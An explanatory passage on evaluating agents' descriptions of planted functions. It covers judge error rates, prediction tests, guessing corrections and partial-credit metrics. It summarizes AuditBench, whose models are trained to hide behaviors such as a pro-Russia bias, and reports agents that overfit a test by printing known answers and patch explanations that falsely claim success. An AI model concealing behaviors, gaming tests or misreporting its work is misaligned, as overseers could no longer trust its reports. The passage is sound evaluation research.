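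Their explanation for most of the failures, that many scores fail when the concept is rare, does seem relevant to judges. If a neuron responds to one input in a thousand, doubling the positive labels makes only about one label in a thousand wrong, so plain accuracy falls from 1 to 0.999. A judge that grades overall similarity has the same difficulty with a rare exception, because the two descriptions agree on almost every input.

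Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each score ranked correct explanations above ones that belonged to other neurons. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0, precision scored 0.80 and intersection over union scored 0.81. This test alone would not reveal that precision cannot detect explanations that are too narrow. Similarly, a judge can reject descriptions of unrelated functions and still fail to notice when a description is missing a clause, so the altered descriptions need to include some that are only slightly wrong.

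#### How a judge's errors change the result

After running the check on many functions, the evaluator can estimate how much the judge distorts a success rate. Let p be the share of an agent's descriptions that are correct, s the share of correct descriptions that the judge accepts, and e the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. The agent's reported success rate is then

s × p + e × (1 − p).

With s = 0.95 and e = 0.40, an agent that is right 50 percent of the time has a reported rate of 67.5 percent, and one that is right 70 percent of the time has a reported rate of 78.5 percent, so a true gap of 20 points is reported as 11.

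The value of e can also differ between agents. Suppose the judge accepts 80 percent of descriptions that only omit an exception, but 5 percent of descriptions with the wrong main rule. If the first agent's mistakes are all omissions and the second's are all wrong rules, the first scores 87.5 percent and the second 68 percent, which reverses their correct order. The evaluator should therefore publish the judge's error rate for each kind of alteration, not only an overall figure.

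### Length, position and model family

A judge may also respond to features of a text that have nothing to do with its accuracy.

*Length* is a concern because a longer description can look more thorough. The evaluator can test for this by adding harmless detail to a correct description and an incorrect one and checking that neither grade rises. If the rubric includes points for simplicity, the added detail may legitimately lower that score, which is another reason to collect the points for each criterion separately.

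*Position* matters most when the judge sees several answers at once. Moving the correct answer from first place to last should not change the verdict. With only one answer and one reference, the evaluator can test for position effects by swapping them. Whether two descriptions specify the same function doesn't depend on their order, so if the judge gives different verdicts in the two orders, one of them is wrong.

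A judge may also give higher grades to text from its own *model family* (models by the same developer). To test this, the evaluator can have models from different families rewrite the same description without changing its meaning, then compare the grades. Using judges from two families is a further check, which is especially useful if they rank the agents differently.

In the black-box study, GPT-4o was both the main agent and the judge, so the judging could have favored GPT-4o's writing. This matters little when the paper compares GPT-4o with itself, for instance with and without the chance to run its own queries, but it could matter in the comparison with Bayesian inference, whose answers went through the same evaluation. Bayesian inference did better once there were enough observations, even though any such preference would have worked against it. With few observations, GPT-4o did better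 on programs and formal languages. The paper suggests that GPT-4o drew on prior knowledge, but a preference for its style could also have contributed.

### When the planted answer is a hidden behavior

Researchers also plant behaviors in full-size language models and have agents look for them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it usually doesn't admit to. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

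In one earlier test, three of four human teams found a planted objective, but people can't repeat a search after learning the answer. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, a 2025 post by Bricken and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog made the test repeatable by replacing the teams with agents. That work used a single model with a planted objective, and AuditBench extends the approach to many models.

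The AuditBench agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the target model until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then lists ten guesses. The run succeeds if a language model judges that any of the guesses captures the planted behavior. Each agent makes 16 attempts per target model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which has another model write varied text for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0 percent.

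This rule is generous, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. It also gives the judge ten chances to accept a wrong guess. If the judge wrongly accepted 2 percent of incorrect guesses, and its errors were independent, a list of ten incorrect guesses would pass about 18 percent of the time. With a 5 percent error rate, it would pass about 40 percent of the time. The results suggest that the judge's real error rate is lower for at least some behaviors. On one model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation, the agent with ordinary chat succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs, so the judge rejected every guess in the other 15.

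A judge's verdict depends on what counts as "capturing" a behavior. One planted model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Some agents saw evidence of this but called it sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) and failed, which seems right because their guess doesn't mention the change over time. For the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, "gives overly positive feedback" describes the behavior but omits who receives it, much as "maps countries to their capitals" omits South America. A judge could reasonably accept or reject that description unless the judge's instructions say whether the condition is essential.

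The reference can also be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the odd behaviors that the original model already had, so an agent may report a real problem that nobody planted. A judge that compares the agent's guesses only with the planted behavior will count that report as wrong. To check that the planted behaviors were present, the researchers ran 50 scenarios on each model, had a language model rate each response from 0 to 10 for the behavior, and counted ratings of 5 or more. Every trained model showed its behavior more strongly than the original. This check covers only the reference, so the judge that reads the guesses needs a separate one.

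### Replacing the rubric with questions

*ExplainBench* (2026) scores coding agents' explanations of the patches (code changes) they each wrote for 297 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5-mini reads each explanation and answers multiple-choice questions about the bug and the patch. The explanation's score is the share of questions GPT-5-mini gets right, rather than a model's rating of its quality.

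Some questions are about what the corrected program should do, and others are about what the agent's patch does. Both kinds can cover the whole program or a single function. For example, GPT-5-mini may have to predict whether a test passes or fails before and after the patch. The benchmark's builders found the correct answers by running the code, so no judge has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. They chose GPT-5-mini over a stronger model because a stronger one might answer from its own knowledge instead of the explanation.

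Running the code also exposes confident but false explanations. For patches that did not make the test pass, GPT-5-mini predicted 79.3 percent of the time that the test would pass, because the explanations described the patches as successful. Every question also has the option "Explanation insufficient to answer", which separates misleading explanations from incomplete ones.

The builders ran several checks that would also suit a rubric judge. They submitted blank explanations, which scored 0 because GPT-5-mini chose the "insufficient" option. They also compared GPT-5-mini's answers with human answers on 40 questions and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human readers sometimes disagreed with each other. In one case, the explanation said that a patch removed some warnings, and two readers drew different conclusions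 about which line of the test would have failed before the patch, so a third person had to decide. The builders also repeated the evaluation with GPT-5-nano, and the agents ranked in the same order. Both models are from OpenAI, so this doesn't rule out a preference the two share.

The questions limit what this method can detect. A false claim that no question covers may not affect the score, but a judge comparing the whole explanation with a reference could deduct points for it.

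## Testing what a description predicts

A good description of a function should let a reader tell what the function will do. In a *prediction test*, the evaluator gives a reader the agent's description, without the function or the reference, and asks the reader to pick or predict the function's behavior. ExplainBench tests explanations of code patches this way, and FIND applies the same idea to planted functions. The score depends on the questions and the reader as well as on the description.

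### FIND's unit test

FIND's version is the *unit test*, which covers string functions, entity modules and relation modules. For each test, Schwettmann and colleagues built three input-output pairs. One comes from running the true function, and the other two are *distractors*, wrong options drawn at random from other functions of the same type. An evaluator model reads the agent's description and picks the pair that fits it best.

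Suppose an agent describes the running example as "maps countries to their capitals". One test might offer these options:

- Germany → Berlin
- Germany → Europe
- ruby → red

The second pair comes from a function that returns a country's continent, and the third from one that returns a gemstone's color. The evaluator should pick Berlin. It repeats this with nine more triplets, and the description's score is the share of correct picks.

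Tests for entity modules show words without outputs. If the module is selective for Greek mythology, the options might be Athena, skiing and GPU, and the evaluator must choose the one the described function would respond to.

### Checking the evaluator

A reader can help find incorrect descriptions only if it can use correct ones. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore ran the tests with several models as readers, giving them the true descriptions. A perfect reader would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.33, the *chance level*.

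| Evaluator | Relations | Entities | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, fine-tuned | 0.998 | 0.981 | 0.956 |
| GPT-4 | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.900 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.888 | 0.955 | 0.680 |
| Vicuna, untuned | 0.400 | 0.390 | 0.345 |

Even a perfect description would have scored very poorly with untuned Vicuna as the reader. GPT-3.5 could match words to concepts but had trouble with string operations, so correct descriptions of string functions would have lost about a third of the points. GPT-4 was good enough, but Schwettmann and colleagues considered it too expensive, and OpenAI could retire the version they used. They chose a copy of Vicuna that they had fine-tuned on about 30,000 of these tests.

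The comparison favors the fine-tuned model because it was trained on these true descriptions. It may have learned which outputs belong to which FIND function instead of how to read descriptions in general. Testing it on functions left out of its training would help distinguish these possibilities.

The score of 0.998 on relations is also surprisingly high, since the relation modules give the right fact only 91.2 percent of the time. One possible reason is that Vicuna runs the modules, so its fine-tuned copy may share their mistakes. Another is that the distractors are so different from the true pair that a wrong capital still looks like the best answer.

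Human readers provide a more independent check. Schwettmann and colleagues paid crowd workers to take the same tests for 25 entity modules and 25 relation modules, with three workers on each test. Given the true descriptions, the workers scored 0.975 on entities and 0.968 on relations. Given GPT-4's descriptions, they scored 0.708 and 0.700, while the fine-tuned Vicuna scored 0.660 and 0.715. The rank correlation between the human and Vicuna scores for individual functions was 0.904 for entities and 0.89 for relations. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of scores put the functions in the same order.

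People and the fine-tuned model therefore largely agree on which descriptions are better. This doesn't show that the tests are hard enough, because both chose from the same options. The human check also left out string functions, which people may need a computer to work out.

### Why vague descriptions pass

Random distractors are usually easy to reject. Suppose an agent describes the road transport module as "selective for transportation", and the options are bus, Athena and GPU. The reader picks bus, just as it would with the correct description.

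FIND's functions for transport, rail transport and air transport could supply harder distractors. But if Schwettmann and colleagues drew distractors evenly from the 139 other single-concept modules, only about 4 percent of tests would include a word from any of those three. In about two-thirds of cases, none of an agent's ten tests would include such a word.

String functions have the same problem. One FIND function replaces the last letter of a word with the next one in the alphabet and then reverses the word, so "apple" becomes "applf" and then "flppa". An agent might report only that the function reverses the word. If the options are apple → flppa, apple → APPLE and apple → bpple, the reader will probably pick the first, because it is the only one that looks reversed. The agent then gets credit even though it missed the letter change.

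Missed exceptions can also go unnoticed. GPT-4's descriptions scored slightly higher on relations with an exception region than on relations without one, although they almost always missed the exception. Schwettmann and colleagues think the test's leniency explains this. Only two of the ten tests fall inside the exception region, so missing it should lower the score by at most 0.2.

However, even a small penalty would lower the scores slightly, not raise them. The options may explain why the penalty disappeared. If Peru → undefined appears beside ruby → red and a river with its length, Peru is the only country, so a reader who expects capitals might pick it even though the output contradicts the description. The remaining difference could be chance, since there are only 25 relations without an exception and 50 with one.

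Schwettmann and colleagues suggest adding more tests from the exception region when detecting exceptions matters. The extra tests would help only if the reader can't find the right pair from its input alone.

### Near-miss distractors

The evaluator can prevent this by choosing distractors that an incomplete description would also fit, or would fit better than the truth. For functions with outputs, this usually means using the same input in all three options:

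| True option | Near-miss distractors | Incomplete description | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru → undefined | Peru → Lima; Peru → Spanish | "maps countries to their capitals" | Peru → Lima |
| apple → flppa | apple → elppa; apple → applf | "reverses the word" | apple → elppa |
| bus | boat; airplane | "selective for transportation" | a guess among all three |

A reader with the correct description should choose the true option every time. In the last row, "selective for road transportation" fits only bus, while "selective for transportation" fits all three words, so the reader has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. If all ten tests were like this, the correct description would score 1 and the vague one would average 0.33. With five such tests and five easy ones, the vague description would average 0.67.

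This helps reconcile two statements in the FIND paper. The main text describes unit tests as more sensitive to small differences than direct grading, because the evaluator can design test cases for a specific behavior, while an appendix describes them as forgiving of vague descriptions. A unit test can be sensitive if someone designs its options, but randomly drawn options will rarely include the ones it needs.

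The evaluator can find near misses by writing down the wrong rules that an agent is likely to report and computing their outputs. For example, the capital rule without its exception returns Lima for Peru. Neighboring categories are a good source of near misses for concepts, but the evaluator should run every distractor through the true function first. Bicycle would be a poor distractor for the road transport module because the module gave it a middling value.

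The test words should also be new to the agent. GPT-4's description of the road transport module listed car, bus, motorcycle and scooter as examples, so a test with bus as the right answer would show only that GPT-4 had copied a result from its own experiments. Truck, ferry and glider would be better test words, provided the module responds to them as expected.

### Correcting for guessing

With three options, a reader can score 0.33 without learning anything from the description. Suppose the reader knows the answer on a share k of the tests and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected score is

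s = k + (1 − k)/3.

Solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (s − 1/3) / (2/3).

A raw score of 0.33 becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. In the human comparison, the fine-tuned Vicuna's average for GPT-4's entity descriptions falls from 0.660 to 0.49, and its average for relations falls from 0.715 to 0.57.

In its printed examples, FIND marks a description in green if its score is above 0.33. With ten tests, that means four or more correct. The chance that a guesser gets exactly j right is

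C(10, j) × (1/3)^j × (2/3)^(10 − j),

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of ten. Adding the chances for four through ten gives about 44 percent. A useless description would therefore get a green mark nearly half the time, which makes 0.33 a weak pass mark for one function. A guesser gets six or more right about 8 percent of the time and seven or more about 2 percent, so a pass mark of seven would be much safer.

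The chance level is more useful for judging an average than a single function's score. Over 200 entity modules with ten tests each, a guesser's average would usually be within about 0.02 of one third. An agent that averaged 0.45 would clearly be doing better than chance, but a score of 0.4 on one function would show very little.

The corrected score can be negative when a guesser is unlucky. Evaluators should keep negative scores in the average, because replacing them with zero would give a guesser an average of about 0.09 over many functions.

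The correction also assumes that a reader who doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among the options, but a wrong description can make the reader score below chance. With the options Peru → undefined, Peru → Lima and Peru → Spanish, the plain capital rule leads the reader to choose Lima every time, so the expected score on that test is 0. A corrected score near zero can therefore mean that the description was uninformative, or that it helped on some inputs and misled the reader on others. Reporting the exception tests separately would distinguish these two cases.

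Evaluators also need a rule for missing descriptions. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a re-run of MAIA, an agent that describes neurons in vision networks, on 100 neurons from each of two networks. The first run produced no description for about 10 neurons in one network and about 20 in the other, so the researchers had to repeat it for those neurons. If an evaluator passed blank descriptions to a reader that always picks an option, each would get about a third of the marks by chance. A blank should therefore count as zero after the correction for guessing.

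### Predicting a neuron's activations

Prediction tests for neurons are older than FIND. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 explain neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 first saw texts in which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be in a given text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

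OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. For a real neuron, a low score is hard to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, the simulator may be unable to use it, or the neuron may have no short explanation. With a planted function, researchers can give the simulator the true description and see how high the score can go, as Schwettmann and colleagues did with their evaluators.

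A high score can also be misleading. EleutherAI, a research group, argues that simulation scoring is biased toward recall. It gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "activates on the word stop" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision.

The choice of test text can produce this bias. Suppose the feature is either on or off, and the simulator predicts activity on every "stop". If "stop" is rare in the text, the correlation is roughly the square root of the precision. When half of the uses of "stop" follow "don't" or "won't", the correlation is about 0.71. When nine out of ten do, it is about 0.95. The broad explanation then looks almost perfect because the text contains few near misses, much as "transportation" looks perfect beside Athena and GPU.

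In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited Bills and colleagues' explanations for the top 0.6 percent of neurons, which GPT-4 itself had rated as well explained. The explanations had a precision of only 0.64, so about a third of the inputs that should have activated a neuron according to its explanation did not.

A weak simulator lowers the score of a good explanation because it can't predict the right activations from it, while a simulator with more background knowledge can raise the score of a poor explanation by filling in what it leaves out. GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and simulated the neurons, so it may have predicted activations from its own vague phrases more accurately than another reader would.

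For vision neurons like those that MAIA describes, a prediction test can use images. A model uses the description to propose some images that should activate the neuron and some that should not, and running the network on those images gives the real activations. The model therefore influences which inputs get tested. A weak model may propose images that don't match the description. A more capable model may still propose mostly cars for "transportation", and that overly broad description would then pass for a neuron that responds only to road vehicles.

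### Explaining the result to a novice

*BoxingGym* (2025) has an agent run up to ten experiments in a simulated scientific domain and then explain its findings to a second model, the novice, which has to make predictions. In eight of the ten domains, the data comes from a probabilistic model that the benchmark's builders wrote, so the true mechanism is known. In the other two, a language model simulates human participants, and the agent has to discover that model's preferences. One of the two agents tested, Box's Apprentice, also writes a statistical program and fits it to the data before sending its explanation to the novice.

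The novice has no list of options, so the evaluator doesn't have to design distractors. But the scores can be unstable. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which reused seven of the domains, reports very high variance for this measure. The variation could come from the experiments, the wording of the explanation or the novice's predictions. An evaluator could have several novices read the same explanation. If their predictions differed widely, much of the variation would be coming from the novices.

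A weak novice may be unable to calculate a prediction from a correct statistical explanation, and a knowledgeable one may predict well despite a poor explanation because it already knows the subject. *BoxingGym* compares conditions with and without prior knowledge of the domain to see whether that knowledge helps or hinders discovery. Testing the novice without any explanation would similarly show how well it predicts from prior knowledge alone.

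But the reader needs some knowledge to use a description. "Returns the capital of a country" is useful only to a reader who knows the capitals. The evaluator can't remove all of the reader's knowledge, but can measure how much it contributes.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) make that baseline central to their test in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They study unexpected behavior in ordinary language models and ask a reader whether a specific change to the prompt would affect it. Nobody planted the behavior, so its true cause is unknown, but they can measure the effect of the change by rerunning the model.

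In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. After an investigating agent renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The explanation that the parameter names caused the mistake correctly predicts this drop.

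Each test is a claim that an edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the cases in between. The false claims come from edits that the investigating agent thought were worth trying, so they are more plausible than random distractors would be.

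The reader sees the original conversation and gives the probability that the claim is true. Karvonen and colleagues score these answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, so an explanation adds information only if it raises the score above that.

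They then gave the reader three tools that extract information from the target model's internal activity. Opus scored between 0.808 and 0.812 with each tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.793 without tools, but 0.654 with a tool that describes the activity in words. Without the baseline, a score of 0.81 could have made the tools look useful.

In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior and gave the explanations to five readers of different strengths. The explanations improved the weakest readers' predictions but made the strongest readers' predictions worse. The researchers attribute this to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The strong readers could already predict well from the conversation, so they had more accuracy to lose. Because an explanation's effect can depend on the reader, evaluators should report each reader's score with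 and without the explanation.

For FIND, the equivalent baseline would be the fine-tuned Vicuna's score with a blank description, which should be about 0.33. A higher score would mean that the model had learned to recognize true pairs without any information about the function.

### Answering questions from the text alone

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, ask readers for specific answers about a fitted statistical model. The explanation is the text that the model prints about itself. In one example, the data follow y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and the fitted model prints

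y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.

The reader might have to predict y when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. In other tests, the reader has to identify which input matters most, or what value of an input would produce a given output. The score is the share of the 200 tests that the reader passes.

GPT-4o, the main reader, passed three of the four tests that the paper prints for this model. It failed the one that required finding an input that produces a target output, although the equation contains everything needed to find it, so a complete explanation can look incomplete when the reader is weak.

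When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 as the reader, most scores fell. They found that GPT-5.4 often correctly declined to answer when the text lacked the information, while GPT-4o tried anyway and was sometimes right by chance. The score for gradient-boosted trees, a standard method, fell from 0.53 to 0.15. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a slightly different prompt, gave most models higher scores than GPT-4o had. Scores from GPT-5.4 and Haiku correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85, respectively, so the order of the models changed less than their scores did. A pass mark chosen for one reader may therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

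An agent can also overfit to a prediction test. Singh and colleagues had coding agents design new models to score well on 43 of the tests, and kept the other 157 for a final check. Some of the resulting models scored much lower on the held-out tests, and the researchers found that these models often printed answers to the 43 known questions in their text. The researchers suggest keeping future tests behind an interface so that the agent never sees the questions or the expected answers.

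## Partial credit for partly recovered behavior

Many of the answers described so far are partly right. "Maps countries to their capitals" holds for 183 of 195 countries, and GPT-4's code for the smooth step has the correct two levels but puts the drop in the wrong place. *Partial credit* gives such an explanation a score between zero and the maximum. Evaluators have several formulas for it, which can give the same answer very different scores.

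### Ways to be partly right

| What the agent gets right | True function | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| One of two composed operations | shifts the last letter, then reverses the word | reverses the word |
| The main rule without its exception | capital, but "undefined" in South America | returns the capital |
| The right form with wrong parameters | 3x + 5 | 3x + 9 |
| One of two concepts | winter sports, or plants and botany | winter sports |
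| A true claim with a false addition | reverses the word | reverses and capitalizes the word |

Exact matching gives several of these reports the same score as a blank one. Code that reverses the word but doesn't shift its last letter turns "apple" into "elppa" instead of "flppa". Every word has a last letter to shift, so this code fails on every word and scores zero, even though the agent found half of the mechanism. An agent that finds the whole mechanism but wrongly adds a step that capitalizes the output also scores zero.

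Researchers in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, have the same problem when they know the true formula. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022) object in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* that an exact-match rate scores a formula with one wrong term the same as a completely wrong one. A lenient threshold, by contrast, hides the errors it allows. GPT-4's misplaced drop passed FIND's error threshold, so it got the same mark as a perfect formula would have.

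### Counting inputs

The simplest partial score is the share of test inputs on which the agent's rule g and the true function f agree:

share matched = (number of inputs with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs).

In the running example, Agent A omits the exception and is right on 183 of 195 countries (93.8 percent). Agent B reports the exception but wrongly extends it to the eight countries of Central America and Mexico, so it is right on 187 (95.9 percent). The scores are only two points apart, even though Agent A missed the exception that Agent B partly recovered.

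The evaluator can instead compute the accuracy within each region and average the results:

region average = (accuracy on the main region + accuracy on the exception region) / 2.

Agent A gets 100 percent outside South America and 0 percent inside it, for an average of 50 percent. Agent B gets 95.6 percent outside (175 of 183) and 100 percent inside (12 of 12), for an average of 97.8 percent. The table also includes two worse answers for comparison.

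| Report | All inputs | Region average | Exception precision | Exception recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: no exception | 93.8% | 50% | no claim | 0 |
| Agent B: exception covers South and Central America and Mexico | 95.9% | 97.8% | 12/20 = 0.60 | 1 |
| Exception covers all 35 countries of the Americas | 88.2% | 93.7% | 12/35 = 0.34 | 1 |
| "Undefined" for every country | 6.2% | 50% | 12/195 = 0.06 | 1 |

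The region average makes each South American country count as much as about fifteen others, so an agent that isn't sure where the exception ends can expect a higher score by making it too broad. An agent that extends the exception to all of the Americas is wrong about 23 countries and still scores 93.7. The average also gives 50 to an agent that answers "undefined" for every country, the same score Agent A gets for knowing 183 capitals. Publishing the two accuracies side by side distinguishes these agents, since Agent A scores 100 outside South America and 0 within it, and the other agent scores the reverse.

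### Scoring the exception as its own claim

Besides the test for corrupted regions, Schwettmann and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent identifies the noise model and the components of a composed function. They propose these tests for agents that report in a structured format, and give no results from the tests.

An exception test must first check whether the agent noticed an exception. An agent can score well on this check by always giving the same answer. Always answering "no exception" is correct for 85 percent of FIND's basic numeric functions, and always reporting an exception is correct for 50 of the 75 relation modules. The evaluator should therefore average the success rate on functions that have an exception with the rate on functions that don't, so that either fixed answer scores 50 percent.

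For functions that have an exception, the evaluator can reuse the precision and recall measures used to score neuron explanations. Here, precision is the share of the reported exception that belongs to the true one, and recall is the share of the true exception that the report covers.

Agent B has a recall of 1 because it covers all of South America, and a precision of 12/20 because eight of its twenty countries don't belong. The *F1 score* combines the two:

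F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Agent B's F1 is 0.75. The agent that names all of the Americas scores 0.51, and the one that answers "undefined" everywhere scores 0.12. Agent A makes no claim about an exception, so its precision is zero divided by zero, and the evaluator should set its F1 to 0.

For a numeric interval, overlap divided by union serves the same purpose. If the true exception runs from 20 to 30 and the agent reports 18 to 34, the overlap has length 10 and the union has length 16, so the score is 0.625. An agent that reports the whole range from −128 to 128 also covers the exception, but scores only 10/256, or about 0.04. An agent that reports 22 to 28, which is too narrow, scores 0.6.

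Overlap gives no credit for a near miss. Answers of 31 to 41 and 80 to 90 both score 0, though the first would be much more useful to someone looking for the fault. Adding the errors at the two ends gives 22 for the first and 120 for the second. Some of FIND's exceptions have no upper or lower end, so the evaluator must cut both intervals off at the edge of the test range before measuring them.

An agent could correctly report that the function treats South America differently but wrongly say that it returns the largest city there. The evaluator needs to mark the region and the output separately, and decide how to combine the two marks.

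Graders should also score noise separately. FIND adds normal, uniform or Poisson noise, which differ in how the random amounts are distributed. An explanation that says only "the output is noisy" is correct for all three, so it should earn less than one that names the right type.

### Counting components

Precision and recall also work for a list of claims. The evaluator writes the reference as a list of components, matches the agent's claims to it, and computes

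precision = (correct claims) / (all claims made),

recall = (reference components found) / (all reference components).

For the function that shifts and then reverses, the explanation "reverses the word" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. For a function that only reverses, "reverses and capitalizes the word" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. Both have an F1 of 0.67, as does "winter sports" for a module that responds to two concepts. The first agent stopped too early and the second invented a step, but F1 doesn't distinguish these errors, so the evaluator should publish precision and recall alongside it.

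A list of components leaves out their order. Suppose an agent finds both string operations but reports that the function reverses the word before shifting the last letter, when it actually shifts first. The agent's list still gets an F1 of 1. But its version turns "apple" into "elppa" and then "elppb", while the correct output is "flppa", and it is wrong for every word longer than one letter. The reference should include the order as a component, or the evaluator should also run the reported steps as a program.

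An agent can inflate its precision by splitting one true claim into several. "Reverses the word, keeps all of its letters and adds none" makes three true statements about one component. If the evaluator counts statements, adding a false fourth one lowers precision only to 75%. Counting each reference component once, however many statements describe it, removes this advantage.

The evaluator must also avoid marking true claims as false. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) has an agent look for several hypotheses in one table of data, and warns against relying only on matches with a planted set. A hypothesis about the right variables may still have the wrong form, direction, conditions or effect size, and a valid one may be worded differently from the planted version. A claim can also be true but missing from the reference, as with banana in the running example. The evaluator can check such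 claims by running the planted function. A true claim that isn't in the reference should receive neither credit nor a penalty.

### Right form, wrong parameters

*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* has a rubric for this case, separate from its rubrics for programs and formal languages. The hidden system is a utility function from economics, which assigns a value to a basket of goods:

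U(x) = (a₁x₁^r + a₂x₂^r + … + aₙxₙ^r)^(1/r).

Here xᵢ is the amount of good i, aᵢ is its weight, and r is an exponent that controls how easily one good can replace another. The weights sum to 1. The agent learns only which of two baskets has the higher U. The prompt gives the form of the equation, so the agent only has to find the weights and r.

The judge awards up to ten points:

- 2 for the correct exponent
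- 6 × (number of correct weights / number of weights)
- 1 if the weights sum to 1 and there is one for each good
- 1 for a simple answer with nothing unnecessary

Any tidy, valid answer earns two points even if every number is wrong. Each weight is either correct or not, so answering 0.3 when the true weight is 0.4 earns zero, just as 0.9 would. The scoring is harsher still because the weights must sum to 1, so if one is wrong, another must be too. With two goods, a valid answer therefore gets either all six points for the weights or none of them.

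For its main results on equations the paper uses a smoother score, 1 − RMSE. RMSE, the root mean square error, is

RMSE = √( average of (estimated parameter − true parameter)² ).

One failure printed in the paper scores very differently on these two scales. The true weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and the true exponent is 0.4. The model answered 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with an exponent of 0.5. Every number is wrong, so the rubric, applied literally, gives 2 out of 10. If the RMSE covers all five parameters, it is about 0.15 and the score is 0.85.

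The rubric's low mark seems more accurate than the score of 0.85. In the model, the first and third goods tie as the most important, but the first is actually one of the two least important. The score looks good mainly because the weights lie between 0 and 1, which leaves little room for large errors. An agent that ignored the data and gave every good a weight of 0.25, with the same exponent, would score about 0.86. The evaluator should therefore publish the score of such a default answer next to the agent's.

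Parameter error is also unreliable when different parameters describe the same function. FIND's periodic functions have the form sin((2π/b)(x − c)), where b is the length of one wave and c shifts the wave sideways. With b = 10, shifts of 2 and 12 give identical outputs, but the parameter error is 10. The evaluator has to convert both answers to a standard form before comparing them, for instance by requiring the shift to lie between 0 and b.

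### Comparing formulas as trees

When a recovered formula may have the wrong form, its parameters may not correspond to any in the true formula. Researchers in symbolic regression then compare the two formulas as trees, with an operation at each branching point and variables and numbers at the ends. The tree for (x + y) × z has five nodes: the multiplication, the addition, x, y and z.

*Tree edit distance*, written d below, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of nodes that turns one tree into another. Changing (x + y) × z into (x + y) + z takes one replacement. Matsubara and colleagues proposed a normalized version, which *A Transformer Model for Symbolic Regression towards Scientific Discovery* (2023) writes as

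min(1, d / number of nodes in the true tree).

The result is 0 for a perfect answer and never more than 1. For (x + y) + z it is 1/5. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) divides by the total number of nodes in both trees, which gives 1/10 for the same mistake, so two papers can report different distances for the same answer.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues also use the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of subexpressions the two formulas share by the number of distinct subexpressions in both combined. The true formula, (x + y) × z, and the answer, (x + y) + z, share four subexpressions: x, y, z and x + y. Each full formula also counts as a subexpression, which brings the total to six, so the index is 4/6, or 0.67.

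The function 30 + sin(x) shows what these measures miss, assuming that the evaluator counts different numbers as different nodes:

| Answer | Edits | Normalized distance | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 30 + cos(x) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 29 + sin(x) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 500 + sin(x) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Both measures give the constant 30 a low score because it contains no wave, even though it passed FIND's numeric test. But they give the same score to an answer that is off by 1 everywhere and one that is off by 470.

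A common definition of exact recovery goes further and ignores the offset completely. As *EditSR* (2026) states it, an answer succeeds if it differs from the truth only by an added constant or a constant factor, and doesn't simplify to a constant. So 500 + sin(x) gets full marks. That makes sense if only the shape of the law matters, but FIND draws an offset for each numeric function, and the agent is supposed to find it.

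Two formulas can also behave alike but have very different trees. *Quantifying Behavioral Dissimilarity Between Mathematical Expressions* (2024) uses the Taylor expansions of sin(x) as an example. These are polynomials such as x − x³/6 that approximate the sine near zero. Each added term improves the approximation but increases the edit distance from sin(x). The paper instead proposes a distance based on the expressions' values. For planted functions, the evaluator can report both tree distance and output error, since an answer with low error but a distant tree is probably an approximation.

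### Adding and multiplying

Suppose an agent identifies the exception region correctly but gets the output there wrong. It scores one half if the evaluator averages the two marks and zero if the evaluator multiplies them.

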